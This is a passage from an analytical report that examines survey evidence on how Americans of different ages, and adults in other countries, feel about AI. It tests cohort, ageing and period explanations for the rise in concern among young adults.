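The under-30 group changes each year as some people turn 30 and others turn 18. Between the 2023 and 2026 surveys, three new birth years replaced three of the group's original twelve, so about a quarter of its members were new. The newcomers may simply have been far more worried than the people they replaced.

Suppose that the three quarters who stayed never changed their minds, and that people of every age within the 2023 group were equally likely to be concerned. The stayers would still be at 42%. For the whole group to reach 55%, the percentage of newcomers who were concerned, N, would have to satisfy

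0.75 × 42 + 0.25 × N = 55

which gives N = 94. About 94% of Americans aged 18 to 20 would have had to be more concerned than excited, when no age group in Pew's series has ever passed 61%.

If a quarter of the group is replaced and turnover alone raises concern by 13 points, the share concerned must be 52 points higher among the newcomers than among the people who left, whether or not those who left were typical. For example, if only 30% of the people who left were concerned, 82% of the newcomers would have to be.

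Starting from 2024 makes the result even more extreme. Only a sixth of the group changes in two years, but concern rose by 16 points, so the share concerned would have to be 96 points higher among newcomers than among leavers. If the leavers' share matched the group's average of 39%, the newcomers' share would have to be 135%, which is impossible.

The same arithmetic applies to the 12-point fall among people aged 50 to 64. That bracket spans fifteen birth years, so three years replace a fifth of it. For replacement alone to produce the fall, the share concerned would have to be 60 points lower among the newcomers than among the leavers. Since 59% of the leavers were concerned, the fall would not quite reach 12 points even if none of the newcomers were. The newcomers were 47 to 49 years old in 2023, when 48% of their bracket were concerned.

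Sampling error weakens these results a little. Pew publishes a margin of ±1.8 points for the whole June 2026 sample and gives margins by age on request. If under-30s made up 16% of respondents, as they did in another national survey from the same summer, there were about 560 of them, with a margin of between 4 and 5 points. The margin on a change between two surveys is wider, perhaps 7 points. If the 13-point rise since 2023 was only 6, concern among newcomers would have to be 24 points higher than among leavers to explain it all. That would put it at about 66%, which is high but possible. If the 16-point rise since 2024 was only 9, it would have to be 93%. Newcomers may have contributed, but most of the rise must have come from people already in the group who changed their answers.

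### How much could ageing explain?

The people who changed their answers had also grown older, so a strong age effect could in principle have made them more worried even if events had no influence. The data alone can't rule this out, but the method of bounds shows how strong the age effect would have to be.

As before, a, p and c are the age, period and cohort slopes, here in percentage points per year. In November 2021 the over-65s were 12 points more concerned than the under-30s. The midpoints of the two groups are roughly 50 years apart, so a − c = 12 ÷ 50 = 0.24. Over the whole series, concern rose by 24, 17, 6 and 16 points in the four age groups. The average rise was about 16 points in a little over four and a half years, or somewhat more than 3 points a year at fixed ages. Rounding down, to be cautious about whether events mattered, gives p + c = 3.

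If events had no effect (p = 0), then c = 3 and a = 3.24. A person's chance of being concerned would rise by more than 3 percentage points a year, so if no one in a cohort were concerned at 20, everyone in it would be by about 51. No attitude is known to change this way with age.

The table adds assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption added | Age (a) | Period (p) | Cohort (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
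| Ageing doesn't reduce concern | 0 or more | 3.24 or less | −0.24 or more |
| Ageing adds at most 1 point a year | 0 to 1 | 2.24 to 3.24 | −0.24 to +0.76 |
| Later cohorts aren't more concerned | 0 to 0.24 | 3 to 3.24 | −0.24 to 0 |

The second assumption allows for a very large ageing effect, with concern rising by up to 50 points between the ages of 20 and 70. Even so, the period slope is more than twice the largest age slope possible under that assumption. The third assumption seemed natural in 2021 but is much harder to defend now that the youngest adults are nearly as concerned as the oldest. The conclusion doesn't depend on it, though, because the age gap in any other year would give nearly the same answer. With the 2024 gap, for example, p is between 2.4 and 3.4 under the first two assumptions.

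The weak point is the assumption of a straight-line trend, because 14 points of the 15-point rise in the national figure came between two surveys. Applied only to the surveys from 2023 onwards, when the trend at fixed ages averaged close to zero, the same assumptions give a period slope between about −0.6 and +0.4. The bounds support a large period effect for the whole series because it includes the 2023 jump, but they can't establish even the direction of any general trend since then.

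The changes after 2023 don't fit the additive model well, because that model lets the age pattern change only as cohorts move through the age brackets. The turnover calculations show that cohorts move far too slowly to raise concern by 13 points in one bracket and lower it by 12 in another within three years. The effect of those years must have depended on people's age, and Luo and Hodges treat this interaction between age and period as the basis of a cohort effect. Whether it becomes one depends on whether people who are young in 2026 are still unusually worried at 35.

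### What finer data would add

Pew's published age brackets are too wide to show whether the rise in concern among young adults stops sharply at some birth year or fades gradually through people's thirties. The 30-to-49 bracket covers twenty birth years, and the over-65 bracket covers more than thirty. A sharp stop would suggest a generation with its own experience, while a gradual fade would suggest something closer to a life stage. Adults aged 18 to 20 in 2026 appear in the series only as part of a larger group, and most of them only once or twice.

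Respondent-level data would remove some of these limits. *Heterogeneous Ordinal Structure Learning with Bayesian Nonparametric Complexity Discovery* (Rafe and Das, 2026) uses the individual answers of the 5,410 people in Pew's August 2024 survey, including the concern question, and reproduces Pew's published percentages to within 0.34 points on average. The paper reports few comparable sets of AI questions in Pew's earlier surveys, but the concern question appeared in all six surveys. With all six files, an analyst could calculate proper margins of error by age. If the files gave exact ages instead of the same four brackets, the analyst could also regroup people by birth year and run Luo and Hodges' test on the diagonals.

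Linking the answers of panel members who responded more than once would bring the larger gain. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a University of Pennsylvania report on two surveys, illustrates this. The centre interviewed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July, and 1,241 people took part both times. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country over ten years fell by 2.4 points between the surveys (confidence interval −7.2 to +2.4). Among the 1,241 repeat respondents, it fell by 1.4 points (−5.1 to +2.3). The second interval is about a quarter narrower because comparing the same people removes chance differences between the samples.

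The correlation between people's answers in the two surveys was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone had kept the same position relative to everyone else. Individual answers therefore changed a fair amount in four months even though the total barely moved, but some of this change is probably noise from people who had no settled view. If attitudes to AI change this easily, a 12-point fall over three years among people aged 50 to 64 is less surprising. Pew data that linked the same people's answers over time could show whether that fall came mostly from worried people becoming less worried, or from larger numbers of people changing their minds in both directions.

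### Trends in other American polls

The closest comparison for the panel's result is a yearly survey by the polling company Gallup and Bentley University, which asks whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of adults under 30 who answered "more harm" was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Among all adults it was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Adults under 30 were 10 points below the national figure in 2023 and 8 points above it in 2026.

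If under-30s are about a fifth of adults, these numbers imply that the share among everyone aged 30 and over fell from a little over 42% in 2023 to about 37% in 2026. Pew likewise found that worry rose among the young and eased somewhat among older people. Gallup's figures also rule out cohort replacement more firmly than Pew's do. If replacing a sixth of the group had caused the 20-point rise between 2024 and 2026, the newcomers would have had to be 120 points more negative than the people they replaced, which is impossible. The two pollsters agree less about how older people's views changed in between. Gallup recorded a dip in negative views among all adults in 2025 that Pew's series doesn't show.

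Quinnipiac University's polls, conducted by telephone with live interviewers, provide a different check because they group people by year of birth, so each group keeps almost the same members from one year to the next. The table gives the percentage of each generation who thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, from *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and its 2026 follow-up of the same name.

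| Born | April 2025 | March 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1997 (Generation Z) | 42 | 55 | +13 |
| 1981–1996 (Millennials) | 40 | 52 | +12 |
| 1965–1980 (Generation X) | 42 | 57 | +15 |
| 1946–1964 (Baby Boomers) | 51 | 58 | +7 |
| 1928–1945 (Silent Generation) | 43 | 48 | +5 |

The youngest group gained people born in 2008 as they became adults. The cohorts are otherwise the same and only eleven months older, so almost all the change happened within cohorts. Ageing could hardly have caused rises this large in under a year, so events are the likely explanation. The margin of error for a change within one generation is probably around 10 points, so the rises among the three younger groups are fairly reliable, but the two smaller rises are not.

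Quinnipiac's results differ from Pew's in that the young don't stand out. Generation X, aged 45 to 61 in 2026, moved the most, while Pew found that concern was falling among people aged 50 to 64. The answer options may explain part of the difference. Quinnipiac offers only a choice between good and harm, while Pew's 50-to-64s moved into an "equally concerned and excited" option. Someone who is torn may well choose "harm" when there is no middle answer, though this is a guess. The disagreement is a reason to treat the fall in concern that Pew found among 50-to-64s with more caution than the rise it found among the young.

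Similar rises in pessimism had different sources. Among Generation Z, the share expecting more good than harm fell from 47% to 36% while the share with no opinion barely changed, so the rise in pessimism mainly reflected a fall in optimism. Among Baby Boomers, the share expecting more good than harm rose from 30% to 33%, and the share with no opinion fell from 19% to 10%. As more Boomers formed an opinion, most of the net shift was toward expecting more harm than good.

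Answers to Quinnipiac's question about concern varied little by generation. In March 2026, 78% of Generation Z, 81% of Millennials, 79% of Generation X and 82% of Baby Boomers were very or somewhat concerned about AI. Only the small Silent Generation was lower, at 72%. Pew found a similarly narrow gap three months later. Quinnipiac's September release, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), put the national share expecting more harm than good from AI at 53%, little changed since March.

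### Expected effects and the people who aren't sure

The age pattern looks different for expectations about AI's future impact. In February 2026, Pew surveyed 5,119 adults about AI's impact over the next 20 years. The table gives the main results by age from *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). It omits people who expected the good and bad to balance out, who made up 23% to 32% of each age group.

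| Age | Society: negative | Society: positive | Society: not sure | Self: negative | Self: positive | Self: not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 48 | 14 | 8 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| 30–49 | 39 | 17 | 12 | 30 | 26 | 17 |
| 50–64 | 38 | 18 | 12 | 28 | 24 | 19 |
| 65+ | 35 | 15 | 21 | 28 | 17 | 29 |

Here the youngest adults are the most pessimistic and the oldest the least, although four months later the oldest were the most likely to feel mainly concerned. "Not sure" answers explain some of this difference. About a fifth of the over-65s had no view on AI's effect on society, and more than a quarter had none on its effect on themselves. This is unsurprising, since only 20% of them had heard a lot about chatbots, compared with 66% of the under-30s. The concern question had no "not sure" option, so older people who feel uneasy about AI but have no view on its future effects can still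 count as concerned.

Among people who gave a view, about 52% of under-30s expected a negative effect on society, compared with 43% or 44% of every other age group. Leaving out the unsure therefore narrows the gap between the youngest and oldest from 13 points to about 8. These two groups had similar expectations about personal effects. About 42% of under-30s and 39% of over-65s with a view expected a negative effect on themselves, and 23% and 24% a positive one. The two middle groups were more hopeful about personal effects. This calculation assumes that the unsure would have split like everyone else, which nobody can check.

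The Annenberg surveys suggest that the age gap isn't only a result of older adults being unsure. In June and July 2026, 47% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over ten years, as did 42% of those aged 30 to 49, 40% of those aged 50 to 64 and 30% of those 65 and over. Only 12% of the oldest group were unsure, and excluding unsure respondents from the youngest and oldest groups still leaves a gap of about 18 points. The size of that gap is uncertain because only 213 respondents were under 30, but the February and March survey showed the same ordering and a similar gap, so young adults do seem more pessimistic about AI's effects on the country.

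Younger adults are not more negative about AI on every question, however. In a February 2026 poll for *The Economist*, the online pollster YouGov (2026) found that younger adults were more likely than older ones to trust AI, although those who trusted it were a minority at every age. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) reports that 42% of people under 30 expected AI's effect on the economy to be negative and 22% positive, compared with 45% and 17% of all adults. The differences are small, but they run in the opposite direction from Pew's and Annenberg's results. Young people may judge AI's effect on the economy separately from its effect on society or on themselves.

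Pew found almost no age difference in views on the speed of AI development, with between 61% and 65% of every age group thinking it was too fast. Among all adults, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) put the figure at 63%, with 19% calling the pace about right, 2% calling it too slow and 16% not sure. In May, though, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of adults thought development was moving too fast, including 64% of those under 30. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, which appears to describe the same poll, put the figure for over-65s at 79%.

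Uncertainty may be responsible here too, since YouGov's three answers add up to 100% and don't include people who aren't sure. If 63% of both the youngest and the oldest in Pew's survey said "too quickly", and 8% of the young and 21% of the old were unsure, as on the question about society, then leaving out the unsure would give 68% for the young and 80% for the old. Those figures are close to YouGov's 64% and 79%, so the two polls may differ mainly in how they count people who have no opinion.

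## Why young Americans became more worried

Most of the rise in concern among Americans under 30 came from people already in that age group who changed their answers. Their reasons matter because each likely explanation leads to a different prediction about their views in ten years.

| Explanation | Who should be most worried now | The same people in 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Fear for entry-level jobs | People starting a career or about to | Calmer once established, while a new set of beginners worries instead |
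| Schooling disrupted by AI | Pupils and recent students | Calmer after leaving education, unless they feel they missed out on learning |
| General gloom | People who are pessimistic about most other things too | As gloomy or cheerful about AI as about life in general |
| Familiarity with the tools | Light users, if use wins people over; heavy users, if it puts them off | Depends on how much they use AI |
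| A lasting mark on the cohort | People of particular birth years, whatever their job or studies | Still more worried than people born earlier or later, allowing for age |

The explanations can overlap. A graduate who can't find work may be pessimistic about everything. If a bad start holds back the rest of their career, a worry tied to their stage of life can turn into a cohort effect.

### The same birth years, a year apart

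The best evidence on young people comes from two surveys that Gallup ran with the Walton Family Foundation, an education funder, and the investment firm GSV Ventures. *How American Youth View and Use Artificial Intelligence* covers 3,465 people aged 13 to 28, surveyed in March 2025. *The AI Paradox* (2026) covers 1,572 people aged 14 to 29, surveyed between 24 February and 4 March 2026. Both samples represent people born from 1997 to 2012, so one generation replacing another can't explain any difference between them.

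| Percentage of Generation Z who say that AI… | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| makes them excited | 36 | 22 |
| makes them hopeful | 27 | 18 |
| makes them angry | 22 | 31 |
| makes them anxious | 41 | 42 |
| can help them work faster | 66 | 56 |
| can help them learn faster | 53 | 46 |
| will help them come up with new ideas | 42 | 31 |
| will hurt their ability to come up with new ideas | 36 | 38 |
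| will hurt their ability to think carefully | 49 | 42 |

The margins of error are 2.4 points for the first survey and 3.6 for the second, so the margin on a change between them is a little over 4 points. The shifts in excitement, hope and anger are well above that.

Anxiety didn't change, though, which doesn't fit well with the explanation that young people have simply become more frightened, whether about their jobs or anything else. Similarly, the lower rows show that far fewer people expected AI to help them with new ideas, but hardly any more expected it to hurt. The share expecting AI to harm careful thinking was lower in 2026, although Gallup treats that result as statistically unchanged. Much of the souring over that year seems to have been a loss of enthusiasm, along with some increase in anger.

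Attitudes to work are an exception because the negative answer itself became more common. Among employed members of Generation Z, the share who thought the risks of AI in the workforce outweighed the benefits rose from 37% to 48%, while the share who thought the opposite fell from 20% to 15%.

### Using AI and liking it

In 2026, 44% of daily users in Generation Z felt excited about AI, compared with 4% of people who never used it. For hope, the figures were 38% and 2%. Anger was less common among daily users (18%) than among non-users (59%). These gaps can't show that trying AI makes people like it more.

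Daily AI users can be more enthusiastic about AI than other people even if using it changes nobody's mind, because people who like a tool are more likely to use it. In a group of 100 people whose opinions never change, 30 might be enthusiasts, 20 of whom use AI every day. The other 70 might be doubters, 10 of whom use it every day because their job or course requires it. Two thirds of the 30 daily users would then be enthusiasts, compared with one in seven of the 70 people who don't use AI every day.

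Other influences could also lead people both to use AI and to like it. Gallup found that pupils' use of AI closely follows their parents' use, and a child whose family uses AI a lot may pick up both the habit and the approval. Gallup acknowledged in 2025 that the link between using AI and seeing benefits in it could run in either direction. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give some people access at random, or follow the same people over time and check whether opinions of AI improved more among those who started using it than among those who didn't.

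Among daily users, excitement fell 18 points over the year, from about 62% to about 44%, and hope fell 11 points. The margin of error on changes in subgroups this small is probably around 9 points, so the fall in excitement is clear and the fall in hope is less certain. Gallup's totals imply that excitement fell from about 37% to about 20% among people who use AI weekly, monthly or every few months. Among people who never use AI, it fell from 10% to 4%. Excitement therefore fell by a similar amount among daily and less frequent users, and it could not fall much among non-users because few were excited to begin with.

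AI use barely changed. Daily users rose from 19% to 22% of the generation, and non-users fell from 21% to 19%. If the amount of use caused the differences in excitement between these groups in 2025, this shift would have raised overall excitement by about 1 point, but excitement fell by 14 points.

Reluctant newcomers seem to explain only part of the fall in excitement among daily users. If every daily user from 2025 had carried on, and the extra 3% of the generation who joined them had felt no excitement at all, excitement among daily users would have dropped to about 54%, roughly half of the actual fall. More people may have started or stopped using AI daily than this assumes, but Zach Hrynowski, a senior researcher at Gallup, also thinks the heaviest users' attitudes changed. The 74's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes him saying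 that this is not a case of adopters loving AI while avoiders feel negative.

The opposite theory, that using AI puts people off, also fails to explain the change in mood. Daily users remain the most positive group by a wide margin, and their excitement fell by a smaller proportion than that of non-users.

### Pupils and their older siblings

If disrupted schooling were the main cause, the most worried people should be those still at school or just out of it. AI has changed school life. The share of pupils who said their school had rules on AI rose from 51% to 74% in a year, and the share who thought all or most of their classmates used it when they weren't supposed to rose from 32% to 41%. Eight in ten members of Generation Z think using AI will probably make it harder for them to learn in the future.

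Within Gen Z, pupils are less worried about AI than adults. In 2025, Gallup found that pupils were more likely to feel excited than anxious about AI, while Gen Z adults were more likely to feel anxious than excited. In 2026, 74% of pupils thought that AI designed to complete tasks faster would make learning harder, compared with 83% of the adults. Pupils also used AI more, with 56% using it at least weekly, against 48% of the adults. The Up and Up's *ai anxiety core*, a newsletter article by a writer whose work the Walton Family Foundation supports, splits the 2026 data at age 22 and also finds that the younger group uses AI more and feels less anxious about it. According to Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026), Hrynowski said that the oldest members of the generation were the angriest.

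The comparison between pupils and adults is imperfect because Gallup reached the 14-to-18-year-olds through parents on its panel, and teenagers may answer differently when a parent has passed on the invitation. The differences are also only slightly larger than their margins of error, but they are the opposite of what the schooling explanation predicts.

The ages in Pew's data also count against the idea that disrupted schooling caused the rise in concern. Most people aged 25 to 29 in June 2026 had finished their education by the time ChatGPT appeared or within a few months of it, and they make up about five of the twelve birth years in the under-30 group. If disrupted schooling had caused the whole 16-point rise since 2024, and concern among 25-to-29-year-olds hadn't changed, concern among 18-to-24-year-olds would have had to rise by about 27 points.

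Schools may still affect how pupils feel. In *Frustration, Skepticism*, an Education Week interview (Walsh, 2026), Hrynowski said that students become a little less anxious and angry when a teacher shows them good ways to use AI. That may be right, but schools that offer such guidance probably differ in other ways, and the national mood worsened in the same year that school rules spread. Schooling is most convincing as an explanation for one complaint, that AI makes it harder to learn.

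### Jobs at the start of a career

Pew asked in 2024 and again in June 2026 whether AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. McClain and Park give these percentages for those who expected fewer:

| Age | 2024 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61 | 73 | +12 |
| 30–49 | 66 | 74 | +8 |
| 50–64 | 69 | 72 | +3 |
| 65+ | 58 | 63 | +5 |

Young adults' general concern rose by 16 points, the largest change of any age group, but this only brought them level with other adults under 65. They are not unusually pessimistic about jobs in the country as a whole, so their outlook on jobs alone can't explain why their concern rose while it fell among people aged 50 to 64.

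A forecast of fewer jobs means different things to people of different ages. A 57-year-old who expects fewer jobs over the next 20 years also expects to be retired for much of that time, while a 22-year-old who expects the same will have to find work in that market. In The 74, Hrynowski offers this as one of his working theories about students who have just paid for a degree. An earlier Gallup study found that 42% of bachelor's students had reconsidered their major because of AI. This life-stage explanation fits the findings that older members of Generation Z are angrier than pupils and that young workers are growing warier of AI. It is weaker at explaining the timing and why anxiety has not risen.

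The most detailed American evidence on whether this fear is justified comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, who used payroll records covering millions of workers. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could affect. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, a gap that had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and there was no sign of job losses across the whole economy.

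The gap remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out technology firms and accounted for interest rates and remote work. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks and came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people. But they call the pattern descriptive and caution that the gap shrinks once they account for education, that some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and that their payroll sample shows larger gaps than national surveys do.

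Evidence from France is similar but milder. In *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post from October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since the end of 2022. But fewer contracts were also ending, and total employment was no different at firms that used AI intensively than at other firms. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29.

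Canadian evidence is mixed. The Statistics Canada study *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) found that employment had generally grown since November 2022, whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. Mehdi and Frenette said it was unclear whether recent trends reflected AI, the aftermath of the pandemic, trade tensions or something else. In November, Statistics Canada again found little evidence that AI was behind the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. By contrast, The Logic reported that Bank of Canada researchers found a widening gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed workers, from 2.2 points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 points in 2025, with almost no difference in how often people lost or left jobs. The researchers cautioned that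 this doesn't establish AI as the only cause.

Young people face a weaker market for first jobs in several places, and it isn't settled how much of that AI has caused. Their attitudes depend more on what they believe the cause is than on the actual cause. A firm that decides not to hire a junior analyst doesn't tell the people who would have applied, so they can only guess why there are fewer openings. The Generation Lab, a polling company that studies young people, surveyed 1,075 Americans aged 18 to 34 in July and August 2026. Of these, 3% said they had lost a job because their employer replaced them with AI, and another 24% said they knew someone who had. Talev (2026) notes in *Youth poll* that research puts the real share of job losses lower.

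The timing weakens the case that the job market caused the worry. The shortfall in exposed occupations grew from zero to 15% between late 2022 and July 2025, yet concern among the under-30s fell from 42% to 39% between 2023 and 2024. People may need a year or two to notice that a job market has changed. Publicity for the Stanford research can't explain the initial rise in concern, which had already reached 47% in June 2025, two months before the first version came out.

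Besides losing out on jobs, some young workers worry that using AI will make them look less capable. *Only 18% of Gen Z workers want to build AI skills* (Lin, 2026) describes a June survey of more than 1,800 American white-collar workers by the talent services firm Seramount. Among those aged 29 or under, 58% used AI in their jobs, about the same as baby boomers (60%). But only 18% wanted to improve their AI skills, compared with 43% of boomers, and 22% worried that using AI would make others question their abilities, compared with 8% of boomers. This is also evidence against the familiarity explanation, since the two groups used AI at similar rates but had very different attitudes.

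The worry has some basis. In four experiments with more than 4,400 participants, Jessica Reif and two co-authors found that people judged employees who got help from AI as lazier and less competent than those who got other kinds of help. The penalty didn't depend on the employee's age, but Reif argues that it hurts beginners more because they have no track record to offset it. If she is right, that extra harm should shrink as they build a reputation. But in a worldwide survey of 3,001 professionals that Lin cites, more people worried about being judged for using AI too little (48%) than for using it at all (20%).

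### Gloom about everything

Young people's worry about AI may be part of a general unhappiness with the state of things. In the Generation Lab poll, 66% disapproved of the president's performance, 48% rated the economy as poor, and 78% said it would be difficult to find a job. The largest group (36%) chose neither party when asked which they trusted more to bring down the cost of living. The firm's chief executive, Cyrus Beschloss, told Talev that young people were "kind of thumbs-down on everything" and that AI was an easy thing to blame.

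This poll shows that young people are gloomy, but it can't show that gloom turned them against AI, because it surveyed them only once and included no older respondents for comparison. Gloom could explain the rise in concern only if it deepened while concern was growing, and the closest available evidence of a trend suggests it did not. In November 2025, a Generation Lab poll of college students found that 40% had a positive or neutral view of capitalism and 67% had a positive or neutral view of socialism. Among all 18-to-34-year-olds in the summer of 2026, the figures were 47% and 68%. The comparison is rough because the groups differ, but it shows no sign of a collapse in attitudes to the economic system.

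The Gallup surveys also give some evidence against general gloom as the explanation, because gloom should have made most answers more negative at once, and only some became so. Anger rose but anxiety didn't, and worry about AI at work grew but worry about its effect on thinking didn't. The share of pupils confident that they would know how to use AI in daily life after leaving school rose from 44% to 56%. In the Generation Lab poll, 71% said that they were at least as comfortable with AI as a year earlier, so at most 29% had become less comfortable.

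Worries about rent and jobs probably affect how people judge a technology they associate with layoffs.

General pessimism probably amplifies young people's reaction to AI, but something specific about AI must also be causing it. A proper test would ask young and old people the same questions about AI, employers, universities and government every year, and check whether opinion of AI fell further than opinion of the others.

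### A mark that lasts

Young people also give reasons that have little to do with their own prospects. Readers who sent comments to The Up and Up mentioned AI's water and energy use, misinformation, and the difficulty of telling which ideas are their own. These readers chose to write in, so their comments don't show how common such views are. But these objections could persist after a first job search ends, and they may help explain why anger rose when anxiety didn't.

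Many of Hrynowski's respondents came of age as the US surgeon general was calling for warnings about social media, and he thinks this may have made them wary of the next technology. That would be a cohort effect in Mannheim's sense. But it doesn't easily explain the timing, because the same people were much more excited about AI in 2025, when they already knew about the harms of social media.

The surveys so far can't establish whether the change in young people's attitudes will last. The cohort's excitement fell by 14 points in a year, so its views have clearly not settled, and evidence on whether early attitudes persist has to come from longer studies of other subjects. A lasting change may not extend to all of Generation Z. Its older members finished school before chatbots and looked for their first jobs as the tools spread, while its younger members had the tools in class. Lasting change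 is more plausible among people who entered work between about 2023 and 2026 than among everyone born from 1997 to 2012.

Of the five explanations, only familiarity fails outright. Worry about starting a career has the most support, though much of it is circumstantial. This explanation implies that today's young adults will grow calmer as they become established in their careers. The first check will be possible by 2031, when the people aged 25 to 29 in 2026 will all be in their thirties and most will have worked for several years. If their concern has fallen by then, while the new 25-to-29-year-olds are as worried as they were in 2026, the life-stage explanation will look much stronger. If their concern has not fallen and the new 25-to-29-year-olds are less worried, a lasting effect on their generation will be hard to dismiss.

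## Age differences in other countries

If growing up with digital technology explains why young and old see AI differently, the difference should also appear outside the United States. People born in the 1990s had the internet in their teens in Stockholm and Seoul as well as in Chicago, so they should differ from their elders in a similar way in all three cities. If national news or job markets matter more, the gap should vary by country and date. A varying gap would count against a worldwide digital generation, but Mannheim's theory would still allow separate national ones, because he thought that only people in the same society share a place in history.

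### Twenty-five countries in 2025

Between January and April 2025, Pew asked 28,333 adults in 24 other countries the question about concern and excitement that it uses in the United States. It asked 5,023 Americans the same question that June. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi 2025) compared adults under 35 with those aged 50 and over. Its chart shows that the older group was significantly more likely to feel mainly concerned in 19 of the 25 countries, though its text gives the number as 18. The table shows the percentage of each age group who felt more concerned than excited in nine of those 19 countries.

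| Country | 18–34 | 35–49 | 50+ | Gap, oldest minus youngest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 18 | 45 | 59 | 41 |
| Brazil | 32 | 52 | 60 | 28 |
| Japan | 14 | 16 | 38 | 24 |
| Spain | 24 | 41 | 45 | 21 |
| Australia | 42 | 43 | 57 | 15 |
| Netherlands | 26 | 23 | 41 | 15 |
| Sweden | 24 | 26 | 36 | 12 |
| South Africa | 26 | 32 | 35 | 9 |
| United States | 47 | 48 | 54 | 7 |

Older adults were more worried than young adults in all 19 countries, by a median of 17 points. The gap ranged from 41 points in Greece to 7 in the United States. The American gap was the smallest because young Americans, at 47%, were the most worried young adults in any of the 19 countries, while older Americans were at least as worried as older people in most of the others.

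Dutch researchers have stated the digital-upbringing theory directly. AlgoSoc's *Mind the A(I)ge gap?* (2024), from a research programme on algorithms and public values, reports that only about 26% of people aged 16 to 24 had never tried generative AI, against about 74% of those aged 25 and over. Claes de Vreese, one of the programme's directors, suggested that young people experiment more confidently because they have never known life without the internet. AlgoSoc also raises homework as a possible explanation. The evidence is mostly about use, and AlgoSoc only suggests that attitudes may follow the same pattern. They don't seem to in Pew's Dutch figures, where adults under 35 were about as concerned as those aged 35 to 49, and only people over 50 were more concerned.

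The same is true of seven other countries, including Japan, Canada, Germany and the United States, where the two younger groups were within 4 points of each other. In Greece, Brazil, Argentina, Spain, Mexico, Poland and South Africa, the bigger drop came below age 35. The theory could explain this difference for some of the countries. Home internet became common later in Brazil than in Sweden, so a 45-year-old Swede is more likely than a 45-year-old Brazilian to have used it as a teenager, and the break in attitudes would fall at a later birth year in Brazil. But current habits could also explain the difference, even if upbringing didn't matter. In Greece, 20% of people who are online almost constantly were mainly concerned, compared with 52% of those online less often, and younger people usually spend more time online.

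South Korea is the hardest country for the theory to explain. Among Koreans under 35, 52% had heard a lot about AI, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over. Only Greece had a wider gap in awareness. But Poushter and colleagues found no significant age difference in concern in South Korea, where 16% of all adults were mainly concerned and 61% felt equally concerned and excited. Young adults were more aware of AI in 24 of the 25 countries (South Africa was the exception), but the age gap in concern was much less widespread.

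The other countries without a significant gap were India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Turkey. Pew interviewed about 1,200 people per country on average outside the United States, so a real gap of 8 or 9 points could easily go undetected. Also, only 74% of people in India and 80% in Nigeria and Turkey chose one of the three possible answers, compared with 95% in Indonesia and 99% in South Korea. The absence of a gap is therefore more believable in Indonesia and South Korea than in India, Nigeria and Turkey.

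An age pattern can also recur across countries for reasons that have little to do with AI. In 19 countries, young adults were more likely than older ones to trust China to regulate AI. Poushter and colleagues found that trust in a country to regulate AI closely follows people's general opinion of that country, so this pattern may reflect young people's views of China more than their views of AI.

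### Before chatbots

The gap seems to have been smaller, or at least less consistent, five years earlier. *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence* (Rice and Wu, 2025) analysed a Pew telephone survey of 32,330 adults in 20 economies, conducted from December 2019 to March 2020. The survey asked whether the development of AI had been mostly good or bad for society. Of those who chose one of the two, 65% said good, ranging from 43% in France to 85% in India.

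Rice and Wu conclude that age explains essentially none of the variation in opinion. Its effect was statistically significant in only six economies. Older people were more negative in Australia, the Czech Republic, Japan, Poland and the United Kingdom, and more positive in Malaysia.

"Essentially none" understates the possible effect of age, because a small effect per year accumulates. In the United Kingdom, each extra year of age multiplied the odds of a favourable answer by 0.99, so a 50-year difference multiplies them by about 0.6 (0.99⁵⁰). If 65% of 25-year-olds were favourable, about 53% of otherwise similar 75-year-olds would be, a gap of 12 points. Because the published 0.99 is rounded, the gap could be from 6 to 18 points. Age can still account for very little of the overall variation, because people of the same age disagree so much.

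Of the 15 places in both surveys, age made a significant difference in four in 2020 and 13 in 2025. Some of the increase comes from method. For 2020, Rice and Wu compared people with the same education, religiousness, trust in institutions and support for science, which would have removed any part of the age gap that came from young people having more schooling. The survey questions also differed. Still, adults under 30 in 2020 had already grown up with the internet, and if that alone had determined their view of AI, a gap should have appeared in more places that year. Most of them may have had little to judge before chatbots arrived, so that their upbringing mattered only afterwards, but in that case the arrival of chatbots is an essential part of the explanation.

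### What predicts a favourable view

The eighth wave of the World Values Survey, which asks national samples about subjects such as religion, politics and family, also asks whether AI is good or bad for humanity. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analysed provisional data from 40,960 respondents in 24 country samples. After weighting, 47% chose good, 35% chose bad and 12% had not heard of AI. Most of the rest didn't know.

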